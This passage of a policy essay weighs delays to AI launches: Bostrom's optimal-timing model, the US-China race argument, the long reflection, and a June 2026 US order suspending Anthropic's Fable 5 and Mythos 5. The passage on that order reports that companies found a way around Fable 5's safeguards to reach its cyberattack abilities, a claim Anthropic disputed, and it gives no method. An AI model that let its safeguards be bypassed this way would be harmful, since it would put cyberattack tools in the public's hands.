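That compares launching now with never launching. Usually the choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). In Bostrom's basic model the best wait is

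*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Risk of killing everyone today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

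The longest waits are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk of killing everyone falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when that risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would cut it by roughly two percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

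In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future, or who value a thousandth year of life less than a fiftieth, should wait longer to launch. People should usually wait less if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. Safety researchers would probably learn fastest in the first months after a finished system exists, because they could test the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means finishing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years.

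The best launch date also differs from person to person. A woman of 80 with cancer might reasonably accept risks that her healthy granddaughter would refuse. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favors a shorter wait.

All of this counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of it. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, and in the discussion he declined to endorse the paper's standpoint as the right one overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent, and worries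 at 58 that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Another weakness of the surgery comparison, which matters more here, is that a heart patient chooses for herself, while whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including the granddaughter. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict but offers no procedure for settling the conflict. The deaths are a strong reason to give patients a say in how long the wait should be, but they don't entitle a company to decide alone.

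Most delays would also cause far fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests. A 14-day wait would cause 2.4 million deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived 14 days sooner and cured every patient immediately. Bostrom expects even very capable AI to improve medicine slowly at first, because treatments have to go through trials. And if researchers developed effective anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence, waiting for it would put people at much less risk. In one of Bostrom's examples, a 50-year delay would then expose people to no more risk of death than a delay of under ten years does now. That supports Amodei's combination of faster drug approval and slower AI development.

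### Rivals who keep going

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Taken literally, that would justify removing any check on AI. Enow describes the fear behind it as a "democracy speed gap", in which an authoritarian government can deploy a new model nationwide within days while a democracy must first comply with privacy and procurement law. Enow replies that unscrutinised systems often fail badly, and that a democracy that gives up its checks to win the race loses what it was competing to protect. The second reply would not persuade someone who expects China to use better AI to win a war, since a defeated democracy would lose its checks too.

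The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reports that Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, which leaves some room to slow down. A company or country that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and stay ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But a legislature can do very little in three months, and a much longer pause would need China's agreement.

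The two governments are at least talking. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that in May they planned a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. According to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026), Bessent said in June that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. If he is right about China's motive, the United States can also use its lead to bargain, and the lead is most useful for that while it lasts. The planned protocol doesn't limit either country's pace, so it is weak evidence that China would slow down. But Bessent's certainty that China would not slow down is no better supported, because nobody has reported a serious offer.

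International rivalry matters much less when a country delays using AI domestically. Chinese progress in AI, for example, does not make it urgent for a British council to let software decide who gets housing.

### The power to stop a release

A government that can block a model can favour some companies, punish others or decide who gets to use the technology. The clearest case so far is the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

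At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no time to work out which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access as Commerce Department Lifts Export* (2026).

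The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the government did not publish its evidence.

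On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but kept Fable 5 offline. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He had said in an earlier letter that Anthropic was committed to helping the government develop standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

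The delay lasted 18 days, and there is no sign of public deliberation during that time. The government held no public hearing, invited no comments and did not explain how it chose the hundred companies. It probably had no legal duty to do any of this, because in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from notice and comment, and from much of the usual court review. CyberScoop reports that the administration imposed the controls after a report from Amazon alarmed it, and lifted them after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic. Amazon, which sells its own AI models, seems to have had more influence on the decision than any member of Congress.

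Secrecy also makes a fair decision look like retaliation. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No public evidence shows that the June order was part of that dispute, but without published reasons nobody can rule it out. That gives other companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials, whatever they think of the officials' technical judgment.

The government's best defence is urgency. If a workaround had given the public a powerful tool for cyberattacks, collecting comments first would have been absurd. As Scheuerman would expect, the executive dealt with the emergency. But urgency justifies the first day or two much better than the following two weeks, when officials could have published their reasons with the dangerous details removed. The order could also have lapsed after, say, ten days unless a court confirmed it.

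Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company, its competitors and its users would all benefit from such a process. Taking this power away from the government would return the decision about what to release to the companies.

### Time that nobody uses

The Commerce Department had to improvise in June partly because the government had wasted the spring. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, which gave officials about two months to prepare before a model of that kind reached the public. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf dispute in which Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. On 21 May, the White House again postponed an executive order on AI, and three weeks later the administration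 acted by letter.

The companies with early access to Mythos could make better use of the same months, because they could use it to find flaws in every major operating system and start repairing their own software. The time was useful only to people who had the model or the authority to act, and the officials had not settled which of them had that authority.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people will conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A pause can also go on too long, because people keep deciding to end it a little later. Deciding beforehand what work will be done during the pause and when it will end, as in the review that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, helps with both problems, but not if the officials who are supposed to do the work cannot agree who is in charge.

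### Centuries of reflection

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a very ambitious delay, the *long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction almost to zero, then work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies or fixing its values for good.

Ord and MacAskill base their case for a long reflection on past moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors that their descendants will find just as appalling. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects their remarks on how long the reflection might take. Ord suggests centuries or more. MacAskill has spoken of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and once of a million years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years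 is the same fraction of it as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan would require something close to a world government. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) points out that great changes usually come from many small choices that push in the same direction. Cities came to be built around the car in this way, for example, and undoing that now would cost an enormous amount. An authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson also expects many people in such a static society to come to see it as proper and even ideal, and he warns that it might last for ever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

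Ord has a partial answer. In his version, life and progress in most areas would continue, as they did in the Renaissance, and people would hold back only from bold steps that could fix the future's course. They could take such a step before finishing the whole inquiry if they were confident enough about its general direction. This is much less oppressive than the world Hanson describes. It works well for a fleet of spacecraft, which is easy to identify and hard to launch by accident, but badly for changes like the spread of the car, which become harder to reverse so gradually that nobody can say when they became too hard. Some person or body would have to decide when such a change counts as a bold step, and would therefore control what gets delayed.

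Humanity may have to make irreversible choices to become safe enough to reflect. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* attributes this objection to Hanson and Felix Stocker. Eliminating nearly all risk of extinction would probably require deciding how to govern the world and whether to settle space, which are among the questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

Economic growth causes a similar difficulty. At 3% a year, the world economy would be more than 350 times its present size in two centuries. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that a 200-year reflection could prepare for such a change only by preventing it. They doubt that a reflection that allowed growth would add anything to the debate free societies already have. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that stagnation could also make people worse at moral reasoning, because people who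 can get richer only at someone else's expense have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons. The essay cites Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners for about two centuries and, the essay claims, produced no great advance. This overlooks the work of Japan's mathematicians, but the example also shows that a stronger rival can end even a long and strictly enforced delay, as American warships did in the 1850s.

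### Who would say that the reflection is over?

Ord hopes for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on one answer. Both hopes leave open who would decide that such agreement had been reached.

A simple majority would probably end the reflection too soon. Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of producing a majority in favour of some irreversible step. Over 40 generations, or about a thousand years, the chance that at least one does so is

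1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Ord therefore suggests large supermajorities for choices that would close off many others. But if 90% must consent to end the reflection, slightly more than a tenth of humanity can keep everyone else waiting forever, as Hanson fears. Bostrom describes how this could happen without bad faith. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reason to wait a few more decades.

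Ord's version reduces the problem by taking one step at a time. People could vote on a single mission to another star without declaring ethics settled. Each refusal could also expire after 20 years, so people who wanted to wait would have to make their case again. A society would still have to choose which mistake it feared more before the reflection could teach it anything.

Handing the question to a superintelligence would be quicker. Goldstein and Salib imagine it doing the equivalent of millions of years of thinking in an hour. People would no longer govern themselves if they had to obey its conclusions, but they might ignore it if it could only try to persuade them. MacAskill called it "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments and leave the judgment to people, at least at first. But people cannot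 judge arguments much faster than they do now, so this would still take a long time.

### Whether a delay lets more people decide

Some delays only move a decision from one small group to another. A delay gives more people a part in the decision when someone outside both the organisation that has to wait and the body that makes it wait can find out enough to object, and can change the result before it becomes too hard to undo.

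| Delay | What an outsider can find out | Whether an outsider can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| US suspension of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Almost nothing while it lasted | Only if officials chose to listen, as they did to Amazon |
| Notice and comment on an American rule | The draft rule and the agency's reasons | Sometimes, with help from the courts |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | What the company and its evaluators publish | No |
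| A three-month hold on a building permit | The plans, if the public office publishes them | Yes, if the office must hear the residents and can refuse |
| A long reflection that 90% must agree to end | In principle, everything | A large minority can prolong it, but a majority cannot end it |

A right to object can have little effect in practice, because companies with legal departments can comment on a 300-page draft much more easily than tenants can. It is therefore worth counting how often objections have changed decisions, as with military target reviews.

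A delay can fail this test and still be worthwhile. The five-second halt in E-mini trading probably stopped a crash, though the public had no say in it. The June suspension may have prevented serious cyberattacks, if the government was right about the workaround. But its defenders can justify it only by that danger, because the public had no part in deciding how long the models stayed offline or who regained access first.
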